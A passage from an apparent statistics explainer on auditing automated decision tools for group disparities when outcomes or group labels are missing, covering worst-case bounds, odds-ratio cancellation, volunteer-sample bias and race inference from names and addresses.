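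| Their rate is no higher than 40% | −8.5 to 15.5 |
| Their rate is within 10 points of that of reviewed cases in the same group | −1 to 11 |
| Their rate differs from that of reviewed cases by the same amount in both groups | 5 |
| Their rate is the same as that of reviewed cases in the same group | 5 |

Knowing the direction of the bias hardly helps, because it may be much stronger in one group than in the other. The last two assumptions give the same answer, but the last one is far more demanding because it requires both groups' estimated rates to be right. The one above it requires only that both rates be off by the same amount, even if that amount is large.

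This approach also shows how much an ordinary weighted estimate assumes. Dominitz and Manski consider an analyst who assumes that, within each demographic group, nonrespondents differ from respondents by no more than some amount in either direction. The middle of the resulting range is the usual post-stratified estimate. Setting the amount to zero is the "missing at random" assumption, and it shrinks the range to that estimate. If the analyst knows nothing about nonrespondents, weighting does not narrow the range, because nonrespondents in every group could have any rate.

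### A poll with a margin of 49 points

Dominitz and Manski applied the method to a national poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College in the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters to get 1,532 interviews, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose either Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points.

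Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to publish a total margin of error, which they define as the square root of the largest mean squared error the estimate could have. If r is the response rate, N is the number of respondents and the pollster knows nothing about everyone else, this is

½ × √[ r²/N + (1 − r)² ]

The first term comes from sampling and the second from nonresponse. In this poll the first is negligible, and the total margin is 49.3 points. The middle of the range, 50.1%, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. If every respondent had backed Trump, that estimate would have risen only to 50.7%. The total margin and the pollsters' margin are on different scales, because pollsters multiply the standard error by 1.96 and Dominitz and Manski do not. Without the multiplier and the pollsters' allowance for weighting, the sampling margin would be about 1.3 points, so the gap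 between the two would be even wider.

They then tried two assumptions about nonrespondents. About two-thirds of registered voters identify with a party, and these partisans divide almost evenly. A pollster might therefore assume that Trump's share among nonrespondents was between 30% and 70%, which cuts the total margin to 19.7 points. Alternatively, supporters of the trailing candidate may be less willing to answer. If Trump's share was between 0 and 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the total margin falls to 5.1 points and the estimate for Trump falls to 49.5%, which removes his lead.

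### Group membership and outcomes in separate files

The same reasoning applies when the missing information is a person's group. The agency might record every applicant's decision and postcode but not their group, while a census gives each group's share of the population in every postcode. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) works out every disparity compatible with two such files when nobody can match individuals across them.

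Suppose 100 people apply from each of two postcodes, and the tool accepts 90 in the first and 70 in the second. If half the applicants in the first postcode belong to group B, the ten rejected people could all be from group B or all from group A. The tool therefore accepted between 40 and 50 members of group B there. In general, the share of a postcode's applicants who are both in group B and accepted is

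- at least the share in group B plus the share accepted, minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative)
- at most the smaller of those two shares.

Adding up the postcodes gives the range for the whole population. In both rows below, each group has 100 applicants in total, so the numbers accepted are also percentages.

| Group B's share of the two postcodes | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Group A's rate minus group B's, in points |
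|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 60 to 100 | 60 to 100 | −40 to 40 |
| 5% and 95% | 85 to 95 | 65 to 75 | 10 to 30 |

The two files reveal almost nothing about the disparity when the groups live in the same places, but when the groups live apart, the files can be used to establish that the tool accepts group A more often, even though no applicant's group is known. The range of possible disparities would also shrink if the postcode nearly determined the decision. It narrows to a single value only if, in every postcode, all applicants belong to the same group or all receive the same decision.

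Analysts often get a single figure by assuming that, within a postcode, decisions are unrelated to group. This gives a gap of zero in the first row and 18 points in the second. But the assumption rules out any difference in how the tool treats neighbours from different groups, which is one of the things an audit should look for. Kallus and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases, because a few recorded features are unlikely to account for the whole connection between group and outcome. They also tried the milder assumption that group shares among people with the same outcome change only gradually as a feature such as income changes.

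They tested the method on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race, so they could hide it and then check the result. They compared approval rates for each racial group with the rates for everyone else, using county, income or both to stand in for race. The ranges all contained the true disparity, but they were wide and all included zero. When they used income alone and added the milder assumption, they could conclude that lenders approved white applicants more often than Black applicants or about equally often, but they could not tell how large any gap was.

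Their second test had a clearer result. They fitted a model to recommend a high or low dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using records of 4,891 patients whose correct dose was known. They wanted to compare how often the model recommended a high dose to patients in each racial group who needed one. This disparity is harder to bound than one in approval rates because the files do not show how many patients in each group needed a high dose, so they derived separate formulas for it. Using two genetic markers closely related to both race and dose, they could establish that the model did worse for Asian patients than for the others. When they added the patients' other medicines, they could also establish that it did better for Black patients than for everyone else combined. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear.

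*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) extends this approach to several incomplete datasets with limited overlap. It reports useful bounds on fairness measures in simulations and tests on real data, even when the model's own data lacks the protected characteristic.

### Missing labels in New York's hiring audits

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish audits by race and sex. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits and found that 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

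Missing group labels can leave the size of a disparity uncertain. Suppose an employer knows that 200 applicants belong to a group and that its tool selected 90 of them, or 45%. The most selected group has a rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. If all 50 belonged to this group and the tool selected none of them, its rate would be 90/250, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If the tool selected all of them, the rate would be 140/250, or 56%, and the ratio would be 1.12.

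Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, although 53% of the audits reported at least one below it. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the possibility that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Both figures are percentages of ratios that could be below the threshold, not estimates of how many are.

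Gerchick and colleagues say that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They also doubt the proportional assumption, because research on how employers collect such data suggests that people who withhold their race or sex differ from those who give it. They call their bounds demonstrative. The calculation holds every other group's selection rate fixed, so the true range can be wider, especially if the group with the highest selection rate is small and includes some of the missing applicants. For groups with very few known applicants, such as Native Hawaiians, almost any ratio is possible when a small amount of data is missing.

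The bounds are also wider than they need to be, because an employer usually knows whether its tool selected an applicant, even if it doesn't know the applicant's race. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50 unlabelled applicants in the example. The group's rate is lowest if the 30 rejected applicants belong to it and the 20 selected ones do not, which gives 90/230, or 39%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 110/220, or 50%. With the other group's rate still fixed, the ratio lies between 0.78 and 1, rather than between 0.72 and 1.12. This narrower range requires no extra assumptions about who the unlabelled applicants are. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish these selection rates along with bounds.

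### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Critics can object that worst-case bounds include absurd possibilities. For the gap in the auditor's example to be −26.5 points, the tool must have wrongly rejected every missing member of group A and no missing member of group B. A range of −26.5 to 33.5 points gives the agency little help in deciding what to do about its tool.

The record of election polls supports this objection. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a series on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes research by Gelman and others on 4,221 polls of state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about twice what the reported margins implied. In presidential elections from 2000 to 2012, the error shared by polls of the same race averaged only about 1 point. Even the unweighted 2024 election study that Chooi examined was typically off by 13 points for Trump, a serious failure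 but far less than 49.

In a follow-up post, *Survey Statistics* (2026) agrees with a reader, Raphael Nishimura, that the factor of two does not generalise, so analysts cannot simply double their margins. A huge opt-in survey can have a large bias and a margin so small that doubling it would not cover the bias. Pollsters also learn the size of their errors on election night, but an agency may never learn its tool's true rate of wrongful rejection.

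Defenders of bounds can reply that a narrower range requires an assumption, which readers should be able to see. According to *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, nonresponse in random samples often exceeds 90%, and most current methods assume that outcomes are missing at random. A 3-point margin of error in such a survey depends on that assumption, which few readers will notice.

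Wide bounds can also be enough for some decisions. With 30% missing, the auditor knows that group B's rate is at least 10.5%, apart from sampling error. If the agency had a rule requiring it to fix any tool that wrongly rejects more than 10% of eligible people, it would have to act, even without knowing which group the tool treats worse.

The bounds also show that double sampling would help here far more than a larger sample. Suppose the auditor randomly picks 100 of the 300 missing people in each group, obtains all their letters, and finds that the tool wrongly rejected 12 in group A and 20 in group B. The estimated rates become 10.6% and 16.5%, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 points. Reviewing these 200 cases narrows the range for the gap from 60 points wide to about 8.

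### Sensitivity analysis

An auditor who can't reach the missing people can use a sensitivity analysis, which falls between worst-case bounds and a single estimate. The auditor varies an assumption over a range of values and reports when the conclusion would change. Dominitz and Manski do this for an imaginary poll with 1,000 respondents and a 2% response rate. By their formula, the total margin of error is 1.6 points if nonrespondents have the same preferences as respondents, 5.1 if they may differ by up to 5 points in either direction, and 9.9 if they may differ by up to 10.

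For a disparity, let d be the rate among a group's missing cases minus the rate among its reviewed cases. The true gap is then

observed gap + u_B × d_B − u_A × d_A

With 30% missing in both groups, the gap is 5 + 0.3 × (d_B − d_A) points. It disappears if d_A is 16.7 points larger than d_B. This would happen, for example, if the missing members of group B had the same 15% rate as the reviewed ones, while the missing members of group A had a rate of 26.7% instead of 10%. Group A's missing members would have that rate if 47% of the wrongly rejected people in the group sent in their letters and 74% of the others did. People who know the applicants can judge whether such a difference is likely, which is easier than judging whether outcomes are "missing at random".

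The result also depends on the decision. If the agency will replace the tool only when the gap exceeds 2 points, a 10-point difference between d_A and d_B is enough to change its decision. When sampling error is included, an even smaller difference matters. With 700 reviewed cases per group, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a difference of only about 5 points between d_A and d_B would bring zero inside the 95% interval.

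Unequal response makes the comparison less reliable, because a bias that is identical in both groups no longer cancels out. If 10% of group A's cases and 30% of group B's are missing, and the missing cases in each group have a rate 20 points above that of the reviewed cases, including them would add 2 points to group A's rate and 6 to group B's. The gap would then be 9 points instead of 5.

A sensitivity analysis does not show how likely each value is, so the auditor still needs to justify the limit on the difference between d_A and d_B. Earlier follow-ups can provide that justification. If they had never found the two more than 8 points apart, the auditor could cite that record and report a gap of between 2.6 and 7.4 points, before accounting for sampling error. The auditor should choose the limit before seeing the new results, because choosing it afterwards can make almost any disparity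 look secure or doubtful.

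## The view that comparing groups does not need a representative sample

An auditor can sometimes compare two groups without knowing the true rate for either. If wrongly rejected people in both groups are equally reluctant to answer the benefits agency's letters, some of the error may cancel out when the groups are compared. Epidemiologists, who often compare disease rates between groups, have taken this idea furthest, and some think researchers should avoid representative samples altogether.

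### The epidemiologists' dispute

Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch gave that advice in a 2013 article. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (Rothman, 2014) summarises the argument. An opinion pollster extends a result from a sample to the population it came from, which Rothman calls statistical generalisation. A scientist wants a correct statement about how nature works, and gets it by comparing groups that differ in little besides the factor being studied. Biologists prefer to study mice with similar genes and living conditions, rather than a representative sample, so that only the treatment differs. Doll and Hill studied smoking and death among male British doctors, who were unlike most smokers in sex, class and nationality, yet other scientists accepted that the findings applied widely.

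Rothman recommends spreading the sample evenly across subgroups to find out whether an effect differs between them, as the agency does when it reviews 500 cases from each group. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) defended this point against criticism from Stang and Jöckel in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*.

Other critics worried that how people enter a study can create a false association. In a large volunteer study by the American Cancer Society, heavy drinkers had a lower risk of stroke, although alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study may be unusually healthy for heavy drinkers, while the moderate drinkers who volunteer are more typical. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) replied to the debate in *When it comes to scientific inference*, endorsing another epidemiologist's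 complaint that the plans for a US children's study rested on a confusion between statistical and scientific inference.

That reply does not address the heavy drinkers, because the comparison within that study is biased. Even a sound comparison may not apply to other populations. Rothman describes studies in which women who chose to take hormones after menopause had less heart disease, while randomised trials found no benefit or some harm. A reanalysis showed that the two kinds of study had recruited women of different ages and at different times since menopause, and that these differences could explain the conflicting results.

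### A cause can travel further than a disparity

Suppose again that the agency's tool wrongly rejects 36% of eligible people with irregular earnings and 6% of everyone else. The agency could confirm that irregular payslips cause the difference by running the same files through the tool twice, once with regular payslips and once with irregular ones. This test would not need a representative sample, and its result would hold for any other agency that used the same tool.

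The disparity between groups depends on who applies. If 30% of group B and 13.3% of group A have irregular earnings, the tool wrongly rejects 15% of group B and 10% of group A. In a region where 30% of each group has irregular earnings, both rates are 15% and the disparity disappears, although the tool has the same fault.

A fairness audit usually reports a disparity in a particular population, so by Rothman's own account it is more like an opinion poll than an experiment on mice. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, agrees that researchers often need, or at least expect, a representative sample to describe a population's health. But Chiolero doubts that descriptive and causal research differ as much as people suppose. In both, the researcher has to know which characteristics change the result and how common they are in the target population. For the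 agency, type of earnings is one such characteristic.

So the argument for studying mice and doctors is of little use to an auditor measuring the size of a disparity. The auditor has to rely on the narrower claim that errors in the two groups' rates cancel.

### When the errors cancel

The odds of wrongful rejection are the number of people wrongly rejected divided by the number accepted. For group A they are 10/90, or 0.111, and for group B 15/85, or 0.176. The odds ratio is 0.176/0.111, or 1.59.

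Within each group, let k be the chance that a wrongly rejected person replies, divided by the chance that an accepted person does. If k is 0.5, half as many wrongly rejected people appear among the replies as there should be for each accepted person, so the odds halve. In general the observed odds are k times the true odds, and therefore

observed odds ratio = (k_B / k_A) × true odds ratio

If k is the same in both groups, it cancels. The table shows several cases, leaving out sampling error.

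| How often wrongly rejected people reply, compared with accepted people | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Gap, in points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often in both groups | 10% | 15% | 5 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Half as often in both groups | 5.3% | 8.1% | 2.8 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| Twice as often in both groups | 18.2% | 26.1% | 7.9 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| Half as often in group B only | 10% | 8.1% | −1.9 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
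| Half as often in group A only | 5.3% | 15% | 9.7 | 2.85 | 3.18 |

In the second and third rows, both rates and the gap between them are badly wrong, but the odds ratio is exactly right. The ratio of the two rates changes slightly. In the fourth row, the disparity changes sign, which happens with these true rates whenever k_B is less than 63% of k_A.

The groups can reply at different overall rates. If everyone in group B were a tenth as likely to reply as people in group A, group B would be underrepresented in the replies, but the odds ratio would not change. Epidemiologists rely on this in case–control studies, the simplest of which compare people who have a disease with a sample of people who don't. Sick people make up a far larger share of the study than of the population, but this does not distort the odds ratio as long as the suspected cause does not affect anyone's chance of selection.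 Rothman considers well-designed studies of this kind as valid as those that follow a whole population.

For the gap to be right, both rates must instead be wrong by the same number of points. If wrongly rejected members of group A reply half as often as accepted ones, group A's measured rate is 4.7 points too low. The gap then stays at 5 points only if k_B is about 0.65, which means the two groups must respond differently. So if an auditor says that people in both groups respond alike, that is a reason to trust the odds ratio but also to expect the gap to be wrong.

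The impact ratio, which compares acceptances, is no more reliable. When k is 0.5 in both groups, the ratio rises from 0.94 to 0.97, so the disparity looks even milder.

### Men and women in the vaccination survey

In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), Yang, Dempsey and colleagues checked whether errors cancel in practice. They took the Facebook survey that had badly overestimated US vaccination and compared its figures for men and women from February to May 2021 with the official counts.

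| | Overall vaccination rate | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 18 points too high | 3 points too low |
| Effective sample size (median) | 7 | 1,999 |
| Loss compared with the actual sample | 99.99% | 98.91% |

Both sources showed that women were more likely than men to have had a first dose, so the survey had the direction right, although it understated the difference. The two errors are consistent with the survey overstating men's rate by 19 or 20 points and women's by 16 or 17. Most of the error was common to both sexes and cancelled out when the two were compared.

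The improvement is large, but about 99% of the sample's value was still lost. The figure of 1,999 may even be too high. The usual formula for the standard error of a gap gives a typical error of 3 points for a sample of about 1,100 people when about 40% of adults have had a dose. An error of 3 points would hardly affect a gap of 30 points, but it could reduce the agency's gap from 5 points to 2, which is no longer above the level at which the agency would replace the tool.

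Yang and colleagues also found that the survey measured changes better than levels. For the change between successive weeks, the median error was 0.7 points and the median effective sample size was 10,113, compared with 15 for the level. Chiolero, however, writes that the survey tracked changes over time poorly. Both descriptions are defensible. The official rate rose by about 3.5 points a week, so an error of 0.7 points is small in absolute terms but about a fifth of the change being measured. An error of that size repeated in the same direction for three months adds up to many points. A large effective sample size therefore does not guarantee that the error is small compared with the difference of interest.

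Yang and colleagues suggest that the survey could also be used to study the vaccination gap between men and women in India, where official data did not report vaccinations by sex. This is riskier than using it in the United States, where 87% of adults were active Facebook users and women made up 52% of the weighted respondents, close to their true share. In India only 40% of adults were active users, and about three-quarters of those were men. Even after weighting, women were 34% of respondents, compared with 48% in the census. Women who use Facebook in India may differ from other Indian women more than male users differ from other men, so the American result is weak evidence that the errors would cancel in India too.

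### When errors differ between groups

In a 2021 experiment, Pew Research Center asked the same questions of three panels recruited from random samples of addresses and three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 people. Its report, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, gives the average error in each group's answers across 25 questions, measured against government benchmarks.

| Group | Probability panels, error in points | Opt-in samples, error in points |
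|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 3.6 to 3.8 | 11.2 |
| Aged 30 to 64 | 1.7 to 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Aged 65 and over | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Hispanic | 3.6 to 3.8 | 10.8 |
| Black, not Hispanic | 3.6 to 3.8 | 7.2 |
| White, not Hispanic | 1.7 to 2.6 | 5.8 |
| High school education or less | 3.6 to 3.8 | 6.8 |

These averages do not include the direction of the errors, so they do not show how wrong a comparison would be. If an opt-in sample was off by 5.8 points for white adults and 10.8 points for Hispanic adults on a question, the estimated gap between the groups would be off by 5 points if both errors were in the same direction and by 16.6 points if they were in opposite directions.

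Two questions in Kennedy's *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* show how much the result can vary. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Question and source | White adults | Hispanic adults | Gap, in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account: benchmark | 40% | 17% | 23 | 3.3 |
| Probability panels | 59% | 31% | 28 | 3.2 |
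| Opt-in samples | 51% | 34% | 17 | 2.0 |
| Has served in the military: benchmark | 10% | 4% | 6 | 2.7 |
| Probability panels | 12% | 9% | 3 | 1.4 |
| Opt-in samples | 16% | 29% | −13 | 0.5 |

On retirement accounts, the probability panels overstated the two groups' rates by 19 and 14 points, but the odds ratio was almost exactly right. On military service, the same panels were much closer to the benchmark rates but showed only half the gap, and the opt-in samples reversed it. The probability panels also reversed a smaller gap in military service, showing rates of 12% for white adults and 15% for Black adults when the benchmarks were 10% and 9%. A survey can therefore get a ratio right on one question and wrong on another, even with the same respondents and the same groups.

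Kennedy, too, suspects that many opt-in respondents recorded as Hispanic were not, because insincere respondents tend to answer "yes" to almost everything, including a question about Hispanic origin. To raise the rate of reported military service from 4% to 29%, such people would need to make up 26% of the recorded Hispanic respondents if they always said yes to military service, or 54% if they said yes half the time.

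The answers about government benefits support this explanation. According to Pew Research Center, only 0.1% of US adults received at least three of four benefits in the previous year, and no demographic group in the study exceeded 0.2%. In the opt-in samples, 16% to 19% of Hispanic respondents claimed to have done so. Few people recorded as 65 or over gave such answers, perhaps because claiming that age meant scrolling a long way down a menu to an early year of birth. For food stamps alone, the opt-in samples overstated receipt by 16 points among all adults and by 25 among Hispanic adults. A comparison based on these samples would therefore have put the rate for Hispanic adults 9 points too high relative to the rate for all adults.

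The formula for the odds ratio assumes that each person's group and outcome are recorded correctly, so it does not cover this problem. Screening reduces the problem but does not remove it. Mercer found that screening with trap questions cut the share of Hispanic respondents answering yes to at least 10 of 15 questions from 13% to no more than 2%. Those who remained still favoured whichever answer came first by an average of 5 points, down from 12. The results also depended on the screening method. Kamala Harris led among Hispanic voters by 9 points before screening, 8 after the trap questions and 16 after a commercial prescreening system removed suspect cases.

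### Volunteers in health research

UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, is probably the most thoroughly examined volunteer sample. It invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that participants lived in less deprived areas than other people invited, and were less likely than the general population to smoke or be obese. According to *Exploring health in the UK Biobank*, UK Biobank maintains that its findings about links between risk factors and disease apply widely even though its participants are not representative.

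The first large comparison seemed to support this view. In *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*, Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) compared UK Biobank's results with those of 18 studies that had ordinary response rates. The risk factor associations were similar in direction but differed in strength.

van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, reached a much less comforting result. They compared UK Biobank with census records for people of the same ages living in the areas from which it had recruited. The census had a response rate of 95%, whereas the health surveys used in the earlier comparison averaged 68%. They also looked at 21 associations between social and health characteristics, while Batty and colleagues had looked only at deaths. All 21 were wrong in UK Biobank. For example,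 people in poor health were about 50 points less likely than others to have paid work in the census, but only 30 points less likely in UK Biobank.

Some comparisons between groups even had the wrong sign. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were about half a point less likely. If people answered the two questionnaires in the same way, poor health must have discouraged older people from volunteering far more than younger ones. For example, if younger people in poor health were 60% as likely to volunteer as healthier people their age, then older people in poor health were only about 23% to 33% as likely to volunteer as healthier people their age, given the overall rates of poor health (9.3% in the census and 4.4% in UK Biobank).

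Weighting the volunteers to resemble the census removed 87% of the bias on average in the associations between yes-or-no characteristics. But the weights used the same characteristics as the associations being tested. When van Alten and colleagues recalculated the weights without the two characteristics in an association, weighting removed about 69% of the bias. The lower figure is a better guide for an auditor, who seldom has population figures for the outcome. Weighting also changed some associations with death. Before weighting, people who did no physical activity had a death rate 1.34 times that of people who did more than 7.5 hours a week, and afterwards 2.03 times.

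Volunteer samples can also distort genetic research, even though people do not know most of their genes when they decide whether to volunteer. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* found that weighting the sample to correct for this bias changed some genetic correlations, which measure how far two traits share genetic influences, by as much as 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Weighting changed heritability estimates by no more than 5%. The largest distortions affected social and behavioural traits, which are closer than most diseases to what a fairness audit studies.

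### Trusting the sign, the ratio or the size

An auditor can trust the direction of a disparity when no plausible difference in selection could have produced it. If group B shows the higher rate and the observed odds ratio is 1.59, the true odds ratio is 1 or less only if k_B is at least 1.59 times k_A. In UK Biobank, selection distorted the comparison of poor health by age by a factor of between about 1.8 and 2.6. An odds ratio of 1.59 from volunteers is therefore weak evidence even about which group fares worse, while an odds ratio of 5 would be hard to attribute to selection alone. Because of sampling error, the observed odds ratio must be even further from 1 to establish the direction.

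To trust the odds ratio itself, the auditor needs evidence that k is about the same in both groups and that the data record people's groups and outcomes correctly. The same condition applies when an earlier decision, such as a lender's approval, determines whose outcomes anyone can observe.

An odds ratio alone does not give the size of the gap, because the same ratio is compatible with many gaps. With an odds ratio of 1.59, a rate of 1% in group A implies a rate of 1.6% in group B, and a rate of 50% implies 61%. The auditor also needs a reliable rate, but for only one group. If a random sample with full follow-up puts group A's rate at 10%, and the odds ratio of 1.59 is sound, group B's rate must be 15%. Needing only one rate could save money when an auditor can reach nearly everyone in one group but not in the other.

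The best evidence that selection is alike in both groups comes from double sampling, in which an auditor follows up a random sample of the people who did not reply. Suppose an outside auditor writes to 1,000 eligible people in each group, 80% of accepted people reply, and the wrongful rejection rates among repliers are 5.3% in group A and 8.1% in group B. If wrongly rejected people in both groups are half as likely to reply as accepted people (k = 0.5), the auditor who visits 100 randomly chosen nonrepliers in each group should find about 25 wrongly rejected people in group A and 35 in group B. If wrongly rejected members of group A were as likely to reply as accepted members, the auditor would find only about five there. After the visits, the auditor no longer needs the errors to cancel, but evidence that selection is alike may help with later surveys that use the same method.

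The agency also has an easier check, because its database shows the tool's decision for everyone it wrote to. If rejected members of group B reply less often than rejected members of group A, while accepted people in both groups reply equally often, k probably differs between the groups. Equal reply rates would be mildly reassuring, but the tool was right to reject some applicants, and their replies could hide a difference among those it wrongly rejected.

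A third check comes from genetics. Variants on chromosomes other than the sex chromosomes should be equally common in men and women. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* reports that some are not in UK Biobank and in the customer data of the testing company 23andMe, while studies that enrol people more passively show no such pattern. No known biological process could cause this, so the variants must be linked to traits that affect men's and women's willingness to take part differently. An auditor could similarly look for a characteristic that outside records show is equally common among eligible people in both groups. A difference among the repliers would show that selection differed between the groups, but finding none would help only if the characteristic were closely tied to wrongful rejection.

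## Whether group membership is recorded well enough

Anyone comparing group A with group B has to know who belongs to each. Random selection, weighting and the odds ratio all assume this knowledge, and worst-case bounds allow for missing entries but not incorrect ones. The benefits agency can ask applicants which group they belong to, rely on a caseworker's judgement, or infer membership from other details in the file, such as a name and address.

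### Self-report, observation and inference

Records of a person's group membership can differ between sources even when nobody has made a mistake, because the sources measure different things. Self-report measures how people identify themselves, within the options on the form. An observer's record measures how somebody else classifies them. An inference from a name and address estimates how common each group is among people with that name and address.

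The best source of data on group membership depends on the claim. If caseworkers treat applicants differently after meeting them, the caseworkers' impressions matter more than the applicants' own descriptions. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, who audited facial-analysis software and grouped people by visible features because the software works from images. The paper warns that results by group depend heavily on the categories and measurements an auditor chooses. The agency's tool has no access to applicants' appearance, so self-report suits a claim about how the tool treats people who identify with group B.

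Official records often mix different sources of information about group membership. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes US health records in which race came from a question with a limited set of answers or from a third party, and notes that self-reported data often have many gaps, which are seldom random. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) combined a survey in which people stated their own race with court records that did not show who had supplied it. The compiler of the court records had estimated which defendants were of Hispanic descent. A difference between two such sources may come from how they recorded race rather than from the people in them.

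Group data can also arrive late. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues found that delays in recording patients' race and ethnicity can distort estimates of health disparities. Health officials then have to choose between an early estimate and a more accurate one.

### Inferring race from a name and address

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but generally bars them from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages. Regulators and researchers have therefore used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race by combining census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods.

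Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. The method multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for B and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then 1.2/(1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. In general,

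P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

A later version also multiplies by the share of each group that has the applicant's first name. The analyst can then use thresholding, which labels the applicant as B because 63% is above some threshold, such as 50%, or weighting, which counts the applicant as 0.63 of a person in group B and 0.37 of a person in group A.

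The calculation assumes that the census tables fit the people under study and that, within a group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. The second assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another, or when a group is very broad. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a high income and live in the eastern United States.

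One test of the method used voters in North Carolina, where almost everyone states their race when registering. With the most detailed addresses, the race it rated most likely was correct for just under 80% of voters. Labelling everyone White would have been correct for 71%, so the method improved on that by less than 9 percentage points.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose that 20% of the people labelled B really belong to group A, and 5% of those labelled A really belong to group B. The true rates of wrongful rejection are still 10% for A and 15% for B. If mislabelling is unrelated to the outcome within each group, the rates by label are

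labelled B: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 10% = 14%

labelled A: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 15% = 10.25%

The 5-point gap appears as 3.75 points. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the two shares of wrong labels, here 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the agency knows this factor, it can divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap, but doing so widens the margin of error by a third. To return to the original margin, the agency would need about 1.8 times as many cases.

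How much mislabelling shrinks a measured gap depends on the relative sizes of the groups as well as the accuracy of the method. Suppose a method mislabels 5% of group A and 10% of group B. If group B is 20% of the population, 18% of the people labelled B are really from group A, and a true 5-point gap appears as 4 points. If group B is only 5% of the population, 51% of the people labelled B are from group A, and the same gap appears as 2.4 points. An auditor therefore can't apply a correction from one population to another with a different mix of groups.

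### When the labels are related to the outcome

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared inferred race with self-reported race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. By self-reported race, the premiums assigned to Black voters were $2.66 a month higher than those assigned to White voters. Using inferred race increased this gap to $3.42, whereas labelling errors unrelated to premiums within each group would have reduced it to $1.71.

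The inferred labels exaggerated the gap between Black and White voters because addresses affected both the labels and the premiums. Black voters in mostly White areas are more likely to be labelled White, and White voters in mostly Black areas to be labelled Black. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, these errors widen the gap between the two groups' average premiums. In the same data, however, the labels slightly understated the gap between Hispanic and White voters, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

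*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why the error can go either way. It imagines a lender with 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood (70 in group A and 30 in group B) and 100 from a poor one (30 in A and 70 in B). Thresholding labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The first two rows of the table are the paper's examples, and the third is an added case in which neighbourhood doesn't affect anyone's chances of getting a loan.

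| Approval in rich area (A, B) | Approval in poor area (A, B) | True gap, in points | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| 80%, 60% | 80%, 60% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

Thresholding exaggerates the gap in the first two rows because it counts the difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between groups. Weighting gives the correct gap only in the first row, where neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. It overstates the gap when the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood and understates it when the lender favours group A.

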